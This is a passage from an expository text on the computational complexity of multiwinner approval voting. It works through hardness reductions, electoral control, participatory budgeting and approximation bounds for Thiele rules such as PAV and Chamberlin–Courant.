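The plain translation doesn't prove this, because the distance also depends on the length of the ballot. In Example A, voter 4 approves three candidates and voter 3 only one. The exact cover $\{c_1, c_2\}$ is at distance 3 from the ballot of voter 4, who approves $c_2$. The committee $\{c_3, c_4\}$ is also at distance 3 from the ballot of voter 3, who approves neither member. The largest distance is 3 for both committees, so they tie.

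Misra, Nabeel and Singh (2015), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting*, fix this by adding private dummies to the ballots until all have the same length $\ell$. A voter who approves no one on the committee is then at distance $k + \ell$, and every other voter is at distance at most $k + \ell - 2$. In Example A, six dummies bring every ballot to three candidates. The exact cover is at distance 3 from every ballot, and any other committee is at distance 5 from at least one. In Example B, every committee is at distance 5 from some ballot. Each dummy is on only one ballot, so we can always replace it in a committee with a real candidate from that ballot, as in the proof for Borda utilities.

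LeGrand (2004), in *Analysis of the Minimax Procedure*, gave the first hardness proof, showing that two variants of the minimax rule are NP-complete. LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta, in *Approval Voting*, give a shorter argument that starts from the version without a fixed committee size, which researchers in coding theory had already proved hard. A fast method for fixed sizes could solve that version by running once for each size from 0 to $m$ and keeping the best result. This argument uses the method many times instead of translating one instance into one election, but it rules out a fast method just as well.

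They also give a simple approximation algorithm, which picks any ballot and adds or removes names until it has exactly $k$. The resulting committee's largest distance is at most three times the best possible, $D$. The optimal committee has $k$ members and is within $D$ of the chosen ballot, so adjusting the ballot to $k$ names takes at most $D$ changes. Going from the new committee to the chosen ballot, then to the optimal committee, then to any other ballot therefore takes at most $3D$ changes. *PTAS for Minimax Approval Voting* (2014) improves the factor from three to any constant above 1.

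We can approximate the largest distance well but not the worst-off voter's utility, even though the rules based on them agree when all ballots have equal length. This is because the distance also counts unavoidable disagreements between a ballot and a committee. In an election built from restricted X3C, an exact cover has a largest distance of $q + 1$ and any other committee has at least $q + 3$. With 100 seats, these distances are 101 and 103, a difference of 2%, while the worst-off voter's utilities are 1 and 0.

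Local search did well on the one real election that LeGrand, Markakis and Mehta tested, the Game Theory Society's 2003 council election, which had 161 ballots, 24 candidates and 12 seats. The ballot furthest from the top-k committee differed from it on 17 of the 24 candidates. The search methods that could swap two members at a time reduced this maximum to 14, the lowest possible.

*Approximation and Parameterized Complexity of Minimax Approval Voting* (Cygan, Kowalik and colleagues, 2016) proves that a method whose running time grows like $d^{2d}$ in the allowed distance $d$ is essentially the best possible if the exponential-time hypothesis holds. OpenAI's new method for 3-SAT, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, contradicts that hypothesis, so the result no longer rules out a substantially faster method.

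### Multiplying the utilities

Another way to protect poorly served voters is to multiply utilities instead of adding them. Economists call this product Nash welfare. Fluschnik, Skowron and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Knapsack*, use the version

$$\prod_{i \in N} \Big( 1 + \sum_{c \in W} u_i(c) \Big).$$

Without the added 1, a single voter with utility 0 would make the product 0, so all committees would tie whenever none of them covers every voter.

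X3C gives a short hardness proof. We use the same election as for Chamberlin–Courant, with $k = q$, and set the threshold to $2^{3q}$. Let $a_i$ again be the number of members that voter $i$ approves. Every committee receives $3q$ approvals from $3q$ voters, so the factors $1 + a_i$ always add up to $6q$ and their average is 2. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means,

$$\prod_i (1 + a_i) \;\le\; \Big( \frac{1}{3q} \sum_i (1 + a_i) \Big)^{3q} = 2^{3q},$$

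with equality only if all the factors are equal. A committee therefore reaches the threshold exactly when every voter approves exactly one member, which makes it an exact cover.

In Example A the product for $\{c_1, c_2\}$ is $2^6 = 64$. For $\{c_1, c_3\}$ it is $3 \times 2^4 \times 1 = 48$, because voter 1 approves both members and voter 6 approves neither. In Example B the best product is 48. The threshold $2^{3q}$ grows exponentially with $q$, but it has only $3q + 1$ binary digits, so a computer can write it down and compare products with it quickly.

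The proof in *Fair Knapsack* starts instead from a packing problem, where the task is to find $k$ non-overlapping sets of size $d$, which may leave some elements uncovered. When elements are left uncovered, averaging over all the voters gives a bound that no committee can reach. Fluschnik and colleagues therefore average only over the voters who approve some member, and get a maximum of $2^{dk}$. The packing problem is hard even when $k$ is small, in the same sense as hitting set, so the voting rule is too.

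Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing the winners. In base 2, a voter who approves $j$ members contributes $\log_2(1 + j)$, so the $j$-th approved member adds

$$w_j = \log_2 \frac{j+1}{j}.$$

The weights are 1, 0.585, 0.415 and so on, always decreasing. With approval ballots, the Nash rule is thus a Thiele rule, and its hardness also follows from the counting argument for weights with $w_1 > w_2$.

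The Nash rule is close to PAV, whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.333, but the two rules can elect different committees. Suppose nine voters approve $\{a,b\}$, five approve $\{c\}$, and there are two seats. PAV elects $\{a,c\}$ or $\{b,c\}$, which each score 14, against 13.5 for $\{a,b\}$. The Nash rule elects $\{a,b\}$, which scores $3^9 = 19{,}683$, against $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ for each of the other two committees.

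Chingoma and colleagues apply the product to groups instead of individual voters. A group is cohesive if it contains at least $n/k$ voters who all approve some common candidate. Their rule counts the members of each cohesive group who have an approved representative and multiplies these counts. In an X3C election with $k = q$, a cohesive group needs three voters, and exactly three voters approve each candidate, so the cohesive groups are the candidates' sets of supporters. If each element lies in some set, the product reaches $3^g$, where $g$ is the number of different groups, only if every voter has a representative. A committee of $q$ members can represent every voter only if it is an exact cover, as before.

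Example A has four cohesive groups, so the threshold is 81. The committee $\{c_1, c_2\}$ reaches it, while $\{c_1, c_3\}$ scores only 36 because it leaves out voter 6, who belongs to two of the groups. In Example B the best score is 54. The regularity of X3C also keeps the number of groups small. In a general election, every large enough subset of a candidate's supporters is a cohesive group, so there can be exponentially many groups. Even writing down the score can then take too long, which may be why the theorem states that the rule is NP-hard rather than NP-complete.

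### Items with costs

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (Rey and Maly, 2023) surveys the version in which each project is funded in full or not at all. Each project is an item $a$ with a cost $c(a)$, and the selected items may cost at most the budget $B$ in total. If every item costs 1 and $B = k$, this is an ordinary committee election, so every hardness proof for committees also applies to participatory budgeting.

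Fluschnik and colleagues define three objectives. The individually best knapsack maximizes total utility, as top-k does. The diverse knapsack counts only each voter's best item, as Chamberlin–Courant does, and the fair knapsack maximizes the Nash product. In their example, every item costs 1 and the budget is 6. There are three groups of 300, 200 and 100 voters and three single voters, and each group and single voter likes different items. The individually best knapsack contains six items for the largest group. The diverse knapsack contains one item for each group and each single voter. The fair knapsack contains three, two and one items for the three groups, in proportion to their sizes, and none for the single voters.

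Costs make even total utility harder to maximize, because sorting items by approvals, or by approvals per unit of cost, no longer works. Suppose the budget is 4, item $a$ costs 3 and has five approvals, and items $b$ and $c$ each cost 2 and have three approvals. Item $a$ ranks first by both measures, but buying it leaves too little for $b$ or $c$. Buying $b$ and $c$ instead gives six approvals.

When items have costs, maximizing utility within a budget is NP-hard even with one voter, because it is then the knapsack problem. The proof starts from the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two parts with the same sum. For each number, we create an item whose cost and utility both equal that number, and we set the budget to half of the total. The voter's utility can then reach half of the total exactly when some of the numbers add up to that amount.

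### Hardness that needs large numbers

The partition proof produces hard elections only if the numbers are enormous. To see why, let $v_i$ be the total utility of item $i$ and let $T[i,x]$ be the lowest cost at which a selection from the first $i$ items reaches a total utility of at least $x$. The best selection either leaves out item $i$ or buys it, so

$$T[i,x] = \min\big( T[i-1,x],\; c(a_i) + T[i-1, \max(0, x - v_i)] \big).$$

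The table has one row per item and one column for each possible total utility $x$. We fill it in row by row and then look for the largest $x$ that can be reached within the budget. With 100 projects and 50,000 voters who cast approval ballots, there are at most 5 million columns and 500 million entries, which a computer can handle. The size of the costs hardly affects the running time. But if the utilities have 30 digits, the table may need $10^{30}$ columns, even though the input fits on a page.

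A problem is weakly NP-hard if it is hard in general but has a method like this one, which is fast when the numbers are small. It is strongly NP-hard if it remains hard even when every number is at most polynomial in the size of the instance. Computer scientists often describe this as hardness with numbers written in unary, where a 5 is five strokes and a large number makes the input long. The X3C proofs establish strong hardness because they use only utilities of 0 and 1 and equal costs.

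The diverse knapsack is strongly NP-hard because it includes Chamberlin–Courant as a special case. A second proof, which does depend on large numbers, shows that the problem is hard even when preferences are single-peaked. Fluschnik and colleagues turn any knapsack instance with $n$ items into an election with one voter per item. Voter $i$ values item $i$ at $3n^2$ times its knapsack value and every other item at no more than $2n$. These small utilities serve only to make the preferences single-peaked. They add up to at most $2n^2$, so they can't make up for one missing unit of knapsack value.

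If the numbers are small, however, single-peaked preferences make the diverse knapsack easy. When we choose items from left to right, how much a new item adds to the voters' utilities depends only on the last item chosen before it, so a table similar to the one above is enough.

For the fair knapsack, large utilities can cause hardness even with two voters and equal costs. For example, we can encode the question of whether two of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 5, half of their total, as a choice of two items. The first voter values the four items at 11, 12, 13 and 14, and the second values them at 14, 13, 12 and 11. Every pair of items is worth 50 to the two voters together, so the product of their utilities, with 1 added to each, is largest when they share the 50 equally. The items for 1 and 4 give $26 \times 26 = 676$, while those for 1 and 2 give $24 \times 28 = 672$.

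With a fixed number of voters and small utilities, this kind of hardness disappears, because a table can list every combination of the voters' utilities. But the table grows very quickly with the number of voters, and Fluschnik and colleagues show that a much better method is unlikely.

Fluschnik and colleagues reduce from restricted X3C to show that the fair knapsack remains hard on single-peaked preferences, even with equal costs and utilities from 0 to 6. They create two items for each set and place them symmetrically in the left-to-right order. Every item has the same total utility, so the product again depends on how evenly the voters share it. One group of voters gets equal shares only if the selection contains both items of a pair or neither. A voter who stands for an element gets 6 from each selected pair, plus 1 if that pair's set contains the element. These voters all get the required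 amount only if each element lies in exactly one selected set. With equal costs and utilities of 0 and 1, however, the rule is a Thiele rule, so the polynomial-time algorithm for rules with non-increasing weights applies on single-peaked preferences.

| Objective | Equal costs, utilities 0 and 1 | Small numbers, single-peaked | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually best | Easy | Easy | NP-hard with one voter |
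| Diverse | NP-hard | Easy | NP-hard even if single-peaked |
| Fair | NP-hard | NP-hard with utilities up to 6 | NP-hard with one voter |

The distinction matters for participatory budgeting because real ballots contain small numbers. Fluschnik and colleagues point out that nobody needs more than a few thousand different values for utilities or costs, so a proof that requires exponentially large ones has little bearing on a city's budget. A city can therefore maximize total approvals exactly, although the problem is NP-hard in general. The diverse and fair objectives remain hard even when the numbers are small.

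The same is true of maximizing the utility of the worst-off voter. *Exploring Welfare Maximization and Fairness in Participatory Budgeting* (2024) calls this rule maxmin participatory budgeting and reports that it is strongly NP-hard. The reduction from set cover at the start of this section already shows this, since it needs only equal costs and approval ballots. The thesis also tests a method that solves an easier version of the problem, in which projects can be partly funded, and then rounds the solution. The rounded selections were optimal on data from real budgeting votes.

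## Proving other questions about the same rule hard

The proofs so far all concern the threshold question, whether some committee reaches a given score. People involved in an election often want to know other things, such as whether the announced committee really won, whether a particular candidate could have had a seat, or whether a few more ballots would have changed the result. Reductions from the same covering problems, with different encodings, show that these questions are hard too.

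### Checking a given committee

Suppose we want to check whether a committee $W$ wins under PAV. We can compute its score quickly, but $W$ wins only if no other committee scores higher. Aziz and colleagues prove that checking this is hard, which implies that finding a PAV winner is also hard.

They start from independent set, which asks whether a graph has $t$ vertices with no edges between them. To put an exact cover problem in this form, we draw a vertex for each set and an edge between any two sets that overlap, then look for $q$ vertices with no edges between them. In Example A, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the only two sets that don't overlap. In Example B, all six pairs overlap, so no two vertices are independent.

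The reduction plants a committee that is almost as good as an independent set.

- Add $t$ new vertices to the graph. Draw an edge from each of them to every old vertex, and one edge between two of the new vertices.
- Create a candidate for each vertex and a voter for each edge, who approves the edge's two endpoints.
- Let $D$ be the largest number of edges at any vertex. If a vertex has fewer than $D$ edges, add voters until its candidate has $D$ approvals. Each added voter also approves a private dummy candidate.
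- Set the committee size to $t$, let $W$ consist of the new vertices, and break ties in favor of $W$.

Any $t$ vertex candidates have $D \cdot t$ approvals in total, and under PAV they lose half a point for each edge between them. The committee $W$ contains one edge, so it scores $D \cdot t - 1/2$. An independent set of size $t$ in the original graph scores $D \cdot t$. No independent set of size $t$ contains a new vertex, because each new vertex has an edge to every old one and the $t$ new vertices have an edge among themselves. Dummies don't help either, because each has only one approval. So if the original graph has no independent set of size $t$, every committee scores at most $D \cdot t - 1/2$, and $W$ wins.

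With $t = 2$, Example A gives an election with 16 voters and $D = 5$. The committee $W$ scores 9.5, but the candidates for $S_1$ and $S_2$ score 10, so $W$ is not the winner. Example B gives 15 voters and six candidates. All pairs of candidates tie at 9.5, and the tie-break elects $W$.

Here $W$ wins exactly when the graph has *no* independent set of the required size, so the answers are reversed. The problem is in coNP, the counterpart of NP in which no-answers, rather than yes-answers, have evidence that can be checked quickly. Anyone can show that $W$ loses by naming a better committee, but the election office has no comparable way to prove that $W$ is the best. Aziz and colleagues show that the problem is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in coNP. A fast method for it would also solve independent set, by swapping yes and no, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

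Two approvals per voter are enough, because an edge has two endpoints and the private dummies bring the other ballots up to two names. Two is the minimum, because PAV is the same as top-k when each ballot has one name. The proof also works for any Thiele rule with $w_1 > w_2$, with a gap of $1 - w_2$ instead of 1/2. The committee size equals $t$, and independent set is hard even for small $t$ in the same sense as hitting set, so Aziz and colleagues conclude that a factor of about $m^k$ in the running time seems unavoidable.

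Sonar, Dey and Misra (2020) prove in *On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner for Multiwinner Voting* that checking whether a given committee wins is also coNP-complete under Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe, for both approval ballots and rankings. In their proofs, the committee being checked consists of dummy candidates.

For Chamberlin–Courant with approval ballots, a short construction is enough. We make $k$ copies of all the voters in a hitting set election, and every voter in copy $i$ also approves a dummy $d_i$. One last voter approves all the real candidates and no dummies. The $k$ dummies together represent everyone except the last voter. A committee that does better must represent everyone, so it needs a real candidate and therefore lacks some dummy $d_i$. Its real members must then represent every voter in copy $i$, so they hit every original ballot. In Example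 A, the two dummies represent 12 of the 13 voters and $\{c_1, c_2\}$ represents all 13. In Example B, no committee represents more than 12, so the dummies win.

### Asking whether a candidate can be on a winning committee

Several committees may tie for the best score, so a candidate's supporters may ask whether the candidate belongs to at least one of them. Under Chamberlin–Courant, $c_3$ belongs to no winning committee in Example A, where $\{c_1, c_2\}$ is the only one. In Example B, $c_3$ belongs to $\{c_1, c_3\}$, one of the five committees that tie for the best score of 5.

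Neither answer here has obvious evidence. Proving a yes requires naming a committee that contains the candidate and showing that no other committee scores higher. Proving a no requires showing that every committee with the candidate scores below the best.

Sonar and colleagues prove that this problem is complete for the class $\Theta_2^p$ under both Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe. This class contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could send one list of polynomially many NP questions to a service that answers them immediately. The algorithm must send all the questions at once, so no question can depend on the answer to another.

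For Chamberlin–Courant with approval ballots, the list has $2n$ questions. For each number $s$ from 1 to $n$, we ask whether some committee scores at least $s$, and whether some committee *containing the candidate* does. The candidate belongs to a winning committee exactly when the largest $s$ with a yes-answer is the same for both questions. For $c_3$, the largest $s$ is 6 for the first question and 5 for the second in Example A, and 5 for both in Example B. Borda scores are at most $n \times m$, so the list is also short for ranked ballots.

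Sonar and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any other in the class by reducing from the question of whether a given vertex belongs to some smallest vertex cover of a graph. This question is harder than whether a cover with $K$ vertices exists, because the size of the smallest cover is not given and the election has to determine it.

With approval ballots, we can do this as follows. If the graph has $r$ vertices, the committee has $r$ seats. For each edge, two voters approve its endpoints, and each of $r$ dummy candidates is approved by one voter of its own. Covering an edge adds two points and electing a dummy adds one, so the best committees cover all the edges with as few vertices as possible and fill the remaining seats with dummies. For example, take three vertices $a$, $b$ and $c$, with edges from $a$ to $b$ and from $b$ to $c$. The committee of $b$ and two dummies scores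 6, and every committee that contains $a$ scores at most 5, so $a$ is on no winning committee. Sonar and colleagues use the same trade-off for Monroe's rule with rankings, where they also need many extra voters so that every member represents equally many.

The theorem gives little support to Sonar and colleagues' suggestion that heuristics are unlikely to do well in practice. Anyone with a program that finds the best score can check whether a candidate belongs to a winning committee by running the program twice, the second time with an extra voter who approves only that candidate. The best score rises by 1 exactly when the candidate does belong to one. With an extra voter for $c_3$, the best score stays at 6 in Example A and rises from 5 to 6 in Example B. For single-peaked rankings, where Chamberlin–Courant is easy to compute, Sonar and colleagues use the same method to answer the question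 in polynomial time.

### Sets as voters

In the reductions so far, each set has been a candidate. If the sets are voters instead, a reduction from a covering problem can show that interfering with an election is hard, even if its winner is easy to compute. In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick asked how hard it is for the person running an election (the chair) to make a favorite win by adding or removing voters or candidates. They studied plurality voting and Condorcet voting, in which the winner must beat every other candidate head-to-head. *Anyone but Him* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2005) extended the analysis to single-winner approval voting, which is top-k with one seat.

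They reduce from X3C with $3q$ elements and $q \ge 2$. There is one candidate for each element, plus the chair's favorite $w$.

- There are $q - 2$ registered voters, who approve all the element candidates but not $w$.
- For each set, there is one unregistered voter, who approves $w$ and the set's three elements.
- The chair may register at most $q$ more voters and wants $w$ to be the only winner.

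If there is an exact cover, the chair adds the cover's $q$ voters. Then $w$ has $q$ approvals and every element has $(q-2) + 1 = q - 1$.

Conversely, suppose the chair succeeds. Since $w$ starts with no approvals, the chair must have added at least one voter, so some element has at least $q - 1$ approvals. To beat it, $w$ needs $q$ approvals, so the chair must add exactly $q$ voters. No element can then gain more than one approval. The added voters give $3q$ approvals to the $3q$ elements, so each element gains exactly one, and the chosen sets form an exact cover.

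In both examples $q = 2$, so there are no registered voters. In Example A, adding the voters for $S_1$ and $S_2$ gives $w$ two approvals and everyone else one. In Example B, any two sets overlap, so adding any two voters gives some element two approvals, which ties it with $w$.

When $q$ is larger, the registered voters force the chair to use all $q$ additions. For $q = 3$, without the single registered voter, two disjoint sets would be enough for $w$ to win by 2 approvals to 1, even if no exact cover exists.

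The limit on the number of additions is also essential. Without it, the chair can add every voter who approves $w$, because each one gives $w$ one point and every other candidate at most one. In Example B, three additions are enough.

*Approximating Electoral Control Problems* (2025) uses another reduction from X3C to show that Condorcet voting is hard to control by adding voters, even when the chair may add any number of them. Every unregistered voter there prefers the same rival to the chair's favorite, so the chair can't add too many. Because the problem is hard even without a limit, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest number of additions unless P = NP.

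Hemaspaandra and colleagues use a similar reduction for deleting voters from an approval election. Each set has a voter who approves only its three elements. Other voters approve $w$ and enough elements to give all candidates the same number of approvals. To make $w$ the only winner by deleting at most $q$ voters, the chair must remove an approval from each of the $3q$ elements, which again requires an exact cover. In Example A, every candidate starts with four approvals, and deleting the voters for $S_1$ and $S_2$ leaves $w$ with four and everyone else with three.

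Preventing a candidate from being the only winner is easy, however. The chair can check the rivals one at a time, counting how many voters who approve the rival but not the candidate are needed for a tie. By contrast, making a favorite win requires it to beat all the rivals at once.

Control can be hard for committee rules because it is hard to determine the winners. *Complexity of Manipulating and Controlling Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* considers a chair who adds voters to get a candidate onto every winning committee. Under PAV and Chamberlin–Courant, deciding whether the chair can succeed is coNP-hard even if the chair may not add any voters. The problem is then to tell whether the candidate is already on every winning committee.

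### Incomplete ballots

Sets can also stand for voters who haven't made up their minds. Imber, Israel and colleagues (2021) study elections in which each voter approves some candidates, rejects others and is undecided about the rest (*Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information*). They ask whether a given committee is *possible*, meaning it wins under at least one way of completing the ballots. They fix the committee size, so winners are easy to compute once the ballots are complete, and any hardness comes from the missing information.

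One of their proofs covers top-k and PAV with only two seats. The candidates are the $3q$ elements and three others, $c$, $d$ and $z$. Each set has an undecided voter who may approve its three elements and $c$. This voter likes $c$ least of the four, so a voter who approves $c$ must also approve the three elements. The voters who approve $c$ correspond to the sets in the cover. The other voters have complete ballots, and the question is whether $\{c, d\}$ is a possible winner.

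The fixed ballots create two opposing requirements. At least $q$ undecided voters must approve $c$, since otherwise $\{d, z\}$ beats $\{c, d\}$. No two of these voters can share an element $u$, since $\{c, u\}$ would then beat $\{c, d\}$. Only an exact cover meets both requirements.

Under PAV, Example A gives an election with four undecided voters and five fixed ones. If the voters for $S_1$ and $S_2$ approve $c$ and the other two approve nobody, $\{c, d\}$ scores 5.5 and ties for first. In Example B, if the voters for $S_1$ and $S_2$ approve $c$, they also approve element 3, so $\{c, 3\}$ scores 6 and beats $\{c, d\}$, which scores 5.5.

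The difficulty depends on the kind of uncertainty. The table shows what Imber and colleagues found for possible committees of a fixed size.

| Undecided candidates | Top-k | Chamberlin–Courant | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voter may approve any combination | Easy | NP-complete for two seats | Left open |
| The voter ranks them and approves some number from the top | NP-complete | Easy | NP-complete |

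If voters may approve any combination of candidates, top-k is easy because a committee does best when undecided voters approve all of its members and nobody else. If voters must approve candidates in ranked order, a voter may have to approve rivals to reach another member of the committee. This does not matter for Chamberlin–Courant, because a committee does best when each voter approves candidates down to the first committee member in the ranking and stops there.

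Checking whether a committee wins for *every* completion is easy for all these rules when the committee size is fixed. We take the rival committees one at a time and complete each ballot in the way that most favors the rival. If no rival comes out ahead, the committee always wins. Checking whether a committee wins for *some* completion is harder because a single completion has to work against all the rivals at once.

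### Small changes to the ballots

Even complete ballots may contain errors. Faliszewski and colleagues (2026) study robustness, meaning how much changing one approval can alter the winning committee. Such a change replaces at most one member under top-k, but it can replace the entire committee under PAV, Chamberlin–Courant and every other Thiele rule with $w_1 > w_2$.

Their example has candidates $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and $b_1, \dots, b_k$, and one voter for every pair $a_i, b_j$, who approves those two. The committee of all the $a$'s and the committee of all the $b$'s both score $k^2$, and any mixed committee of $k$ members scores less because some voter approves two of them. One more voter approves only $b_1$, so the $b$'s win. If this voter switches to $a_1$, the $a$'s win. When $k = 3$, the election has ten voters, and this one switch replaces all three committee members.

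They also prove that it is NP-hard to tell whether changing one approval would change the set of winning committees. The proof plants a default committee, as Aziz and colleagues do, but this one scores slightly more than a solution to X3C would. For every set candidate and every default candidate, several voters approve both, so committees that mix the two score too little to affect the result. Under PAV, the election from Example A has 104 voters, and the default committee scores 56 while the exact cover scores 54. Moving one approval from the default committee to the exact cover makes them tie at 55. In Example B, the best committee of set candidates scores 53.5, so one change can raise it to at most 54.5, and the default committee still wins.

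Faliszewski and colleagues prove NP-hardness for PAV and Chamberlin–Courant, but not NP-completeness. The natural evidence for a yes-answer would be the change, but checking it requires recomputing the winners, which is also hard.

### Hardness as a cost and as protection

Hardness is a drawback when computing winners, because somebody has to find the winning committee. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick saw the hardness of control as an advantage, since a chair who can't work out which voters to add can't use them to rig the election. Hemaspaandra and colleagues call a system "resistant" to a type of control if that control is possible but NP-complete to carry out. They assume that the chair knows every ballot, and point out that hardness proved under this assumption also holds in models that allow the chair to know less.

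Researchers interpret the hardness of strategic voting in the same way. Aziz and colleagues also study how voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under PAV, satisfaction approval voting and the version of PAV that adds one member at a time. In their results, only the last is both easy to compute and hard to manipulate, which they count in its favor.

A hardness theorem for robustness may hinder both someone trying to change the result with one altered approval and an auditor checking whether a recording error could have mattered.

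Procaccia and colleagues explain why hardness is a much stronger argument against a rule than for one. NP-hardness concerns the worst case. An election whose result takes centuries to compute is unacceptable even if such elections are rare, so worst-case hardness of finding the winner is a serious objection to a rule. Worst-case hardness of manipulation is a weaker argument for a rule, because protection has to work in the elections people actually hold, and a manipulation problem can be NP-hard even if manipulation is often possible.

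Aziz and colleagues give an example in which a PAV voter can find a successful manipulation by hand. Six voters elect two of the candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$. Voter 1 approves $a$ and $c$, three voters approve $a$ and $b$, one approves only $c$, and one approves only $a$. The committees $\{a,b\}$ and $\{a,c\}$ tie at 6.5, and the alphabetical tie-break elects $\{a,b\}$. If voter 1 leaves $a$ off the ballot, $\{a,c\}$ wins by 6 to 5.5, and voter 1 gets both candidates he or she likes.

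## Proving that near-optimal committees are hard to find

The proofs so far concern exact answers. They do not rule out a fast way to find a committee that reaches 99% of the best score, which might be good enough for a city or an airline. In an X3C election with 100 seats, and so 300 voters, an exact cover scores 300 under Chamberlin–Courant and every other committee scores at most 299. A method that guarantees 99% of the best score may return a committee with 297 points whether or not an exact cover exists, so it doesn't solve X3C.

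A method has approximation ratio $r$, a number between 0 and 1, if on every election its committee scores at least $r$ times the best score. For minimization problems, $r$ is at least 1 and the result must be at most $r$ times the minimum. The ratio is a worst-case guarantee, and the method may do much better on some elections.

Proving that no polynomial-time algorithm reaches a given ratio takes a reduction with a gap. Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns every yes-instance of an NP-hard problem into an election with a best score of at least $s$, and every no-instance into one with a best score below $\rho s$. An algorithm with ratio $\rho$ would return a committee scoring at least $\rho s$ exactly when the original instance is a yes-instance. It would therefore solve the NP-hard problem, which is impossible in polynomial time unless P = NP. The hard part is creating the first gap.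 Gap-preserving reductions, which keep yes-instances and no-instances a fixed fraction apart, can then carry it over to other problems.

### Feige's threshold and the greedy method

Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that, for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish maximum coverage instances in which $k$ sets cover all the elements from those in which no $k$ sets cover more than a fraction $1 - 1/e + \varepsilon$ of them, where $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.632. The direct encoding, with elements as voters and sets as candidates, preserves this gap exactly, because a committee's Chamberlin–Courant score is the number of elements it covers. With $n$ voters, the best score for a committee of size $k$ is $n$ in the first case and at most $(1 - 1/e + \varepsilon)n$ in the second. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for approval Chamberlin–Courant has an approximation ratio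 above $1 - 1/e$.

Barman, Fawzi and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage*, recall that Feige obtained this limit from one for set cover, the problem of covering all $n$ elements with as few sets as possible. The greedy method needs at most about $\ln n$ times the minimum number of sets, and Feige proved that this is essentially the best factor. Suppose a fast method could always choose $k$ sets that cover at least 70% of the most that $k$ sets can cover. If $k$ sets can cover every element, we could apply the method repeatedly to the elements still uncovered. Each round would leave at most 30% of them, so a million elements would take at most 12 rounds and $12k$ sets. At 63.2% per round, the same calculation gives 14 rounds, which matches $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$. A better ratio for maximum coverage would therefore beat the limit for set cover.

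The greedy method, which adds one member at a time, achieves at least 0.632 of the best score. At every step, adding all $k$ members of the best committee would close the gap to the best score, so one of them alone must close at least $1/k$ of it. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the best score, which is always less than $1/e$.

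The bound is exact for two seats. Suppose eight voters elect two of the candidates $a$, $b$ and $c$. Voters 1 to 4 approve $a$, voters 5 to 8 approve $b$, and voters 1, 2, 5 and 6 approve $c$. Each candidate has four approvals, so the greedy algorithm may pick $c$ first, depending on how it breaks ties. Adding $a$ or $b$ then covers only two more voters, for a score of 6. The committee $\{a,b\}$ scores 8, so the ratio is $0.75 = 1 - (1/2)^2$.

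The argument relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a candidate never adds more to a large committee than to a smaller one inside it. Skowron and colleagues prove that every rule whose weights never increase has this property, for arbitrary non-negative utilities, by splitting the weights into layers. With three seats, PAV's weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 are 1/2 times the rule that counts only a voter's best member, plus 1/6 times the rule that counts the best two, plus 1/3 times the rule that counts all three. Each layer has diminishing returns, so the sum does too. The ratio 0.632 is the best possible for this class because it includes Chamberlin–Courant.

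The greedy method for PAV is itself a voting rule, which Thiele also devised and Sweden used briefly in the early 1900s. This matters because an approximate election result can cause a dispute, unlike an approximate film recommendation. Skowron, Faliszewski and Slinko describe a party that finds a better committee than the one the electoral commission announced. They suggest that the law could name the algorithm, which then becomes the voting rule, or the commission could publish the ballots and accept any better committee submitted before a deadline.

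### Tight ratios for Thiele rules

Chamberlin–Courant is the hardest Thiele rule to approximate. Other rules give a voter something for a second approved member, so overlaps cost less. Barman, Fawzi and Fermé (2020), in *Tight Approximation Guarantees for Concave Coverage Problems*, determine the exact limit for every rule with weights that never rise and that tend to 0. Let $w_1 = 1$ and write $\varphi(j) = w_1 + \dots + w_j$ for the points a voter contributes with $j$ approved members. The best ratio is

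$$\min_{x = 1, 2, 3, \dots} \frac{\mathbb{E}[\varphi(X_x)]}{\varphi(x)},$$

where $X_x$ is a Poisson variable with mean $x$. Such a variable counts how many of a large number of unlikely, independent events happen when $x$ of them happen on average. The chance that none happens is $e^{-x}$.

For Chamberlin–Courant, the minimum is at $x = 1$. A voter contributes a point if $X_1$ is at least 1, which has probability $1 - 1/e$, so the formula gives Feige's threshold. For the rule that counts each voter's first $L$ approved members equally, the minimum is at $x = L$ and equals

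$$1 - \frac{L^L e^{-L}}{L!}.$$

This ratio is 0.632 for $L = 1$ and 0.729 for $L = 2$. For large $L$ it is roughly $1 - 1/\sqrt{2\pi L}$, or about 0.96 for $L = 100$. The increase makes sense because the rule gets closer to top-k as $L$ grows.

For PAV the minimum is again at $x = 1$. A voter earns the $j$-th weight, $1/j$, if they have at least $j$ approved members, so the ratio is

$$\sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{P(X_1 \ge j)}{j} = 0.632 + 0.132 + 0.027 + 0.005 + 0.001 + \dots \approx 0.797.$$

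The same formula gives the limits for other weights.

| Weights | Best possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, … (Chamberlin–Courant) | 0.632 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 0.708 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 0.729 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, … | 0.776 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/4, … (a library where half the journals are out on loan) | 0.787 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0, … | 0.791 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, … (PAV) | 0.797 |
| 1, 0.585, 0.415, … (the Nash rule) | 0.827 |

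The ratio in the last row applies to the sum of the logarithms, not to the product. With 300 voters and an exact cover, the best product is $2^{300}$. A committee that reaches 82.7% of the best sum may have a product of only $2^{248}$, a tiny fraction of the best.

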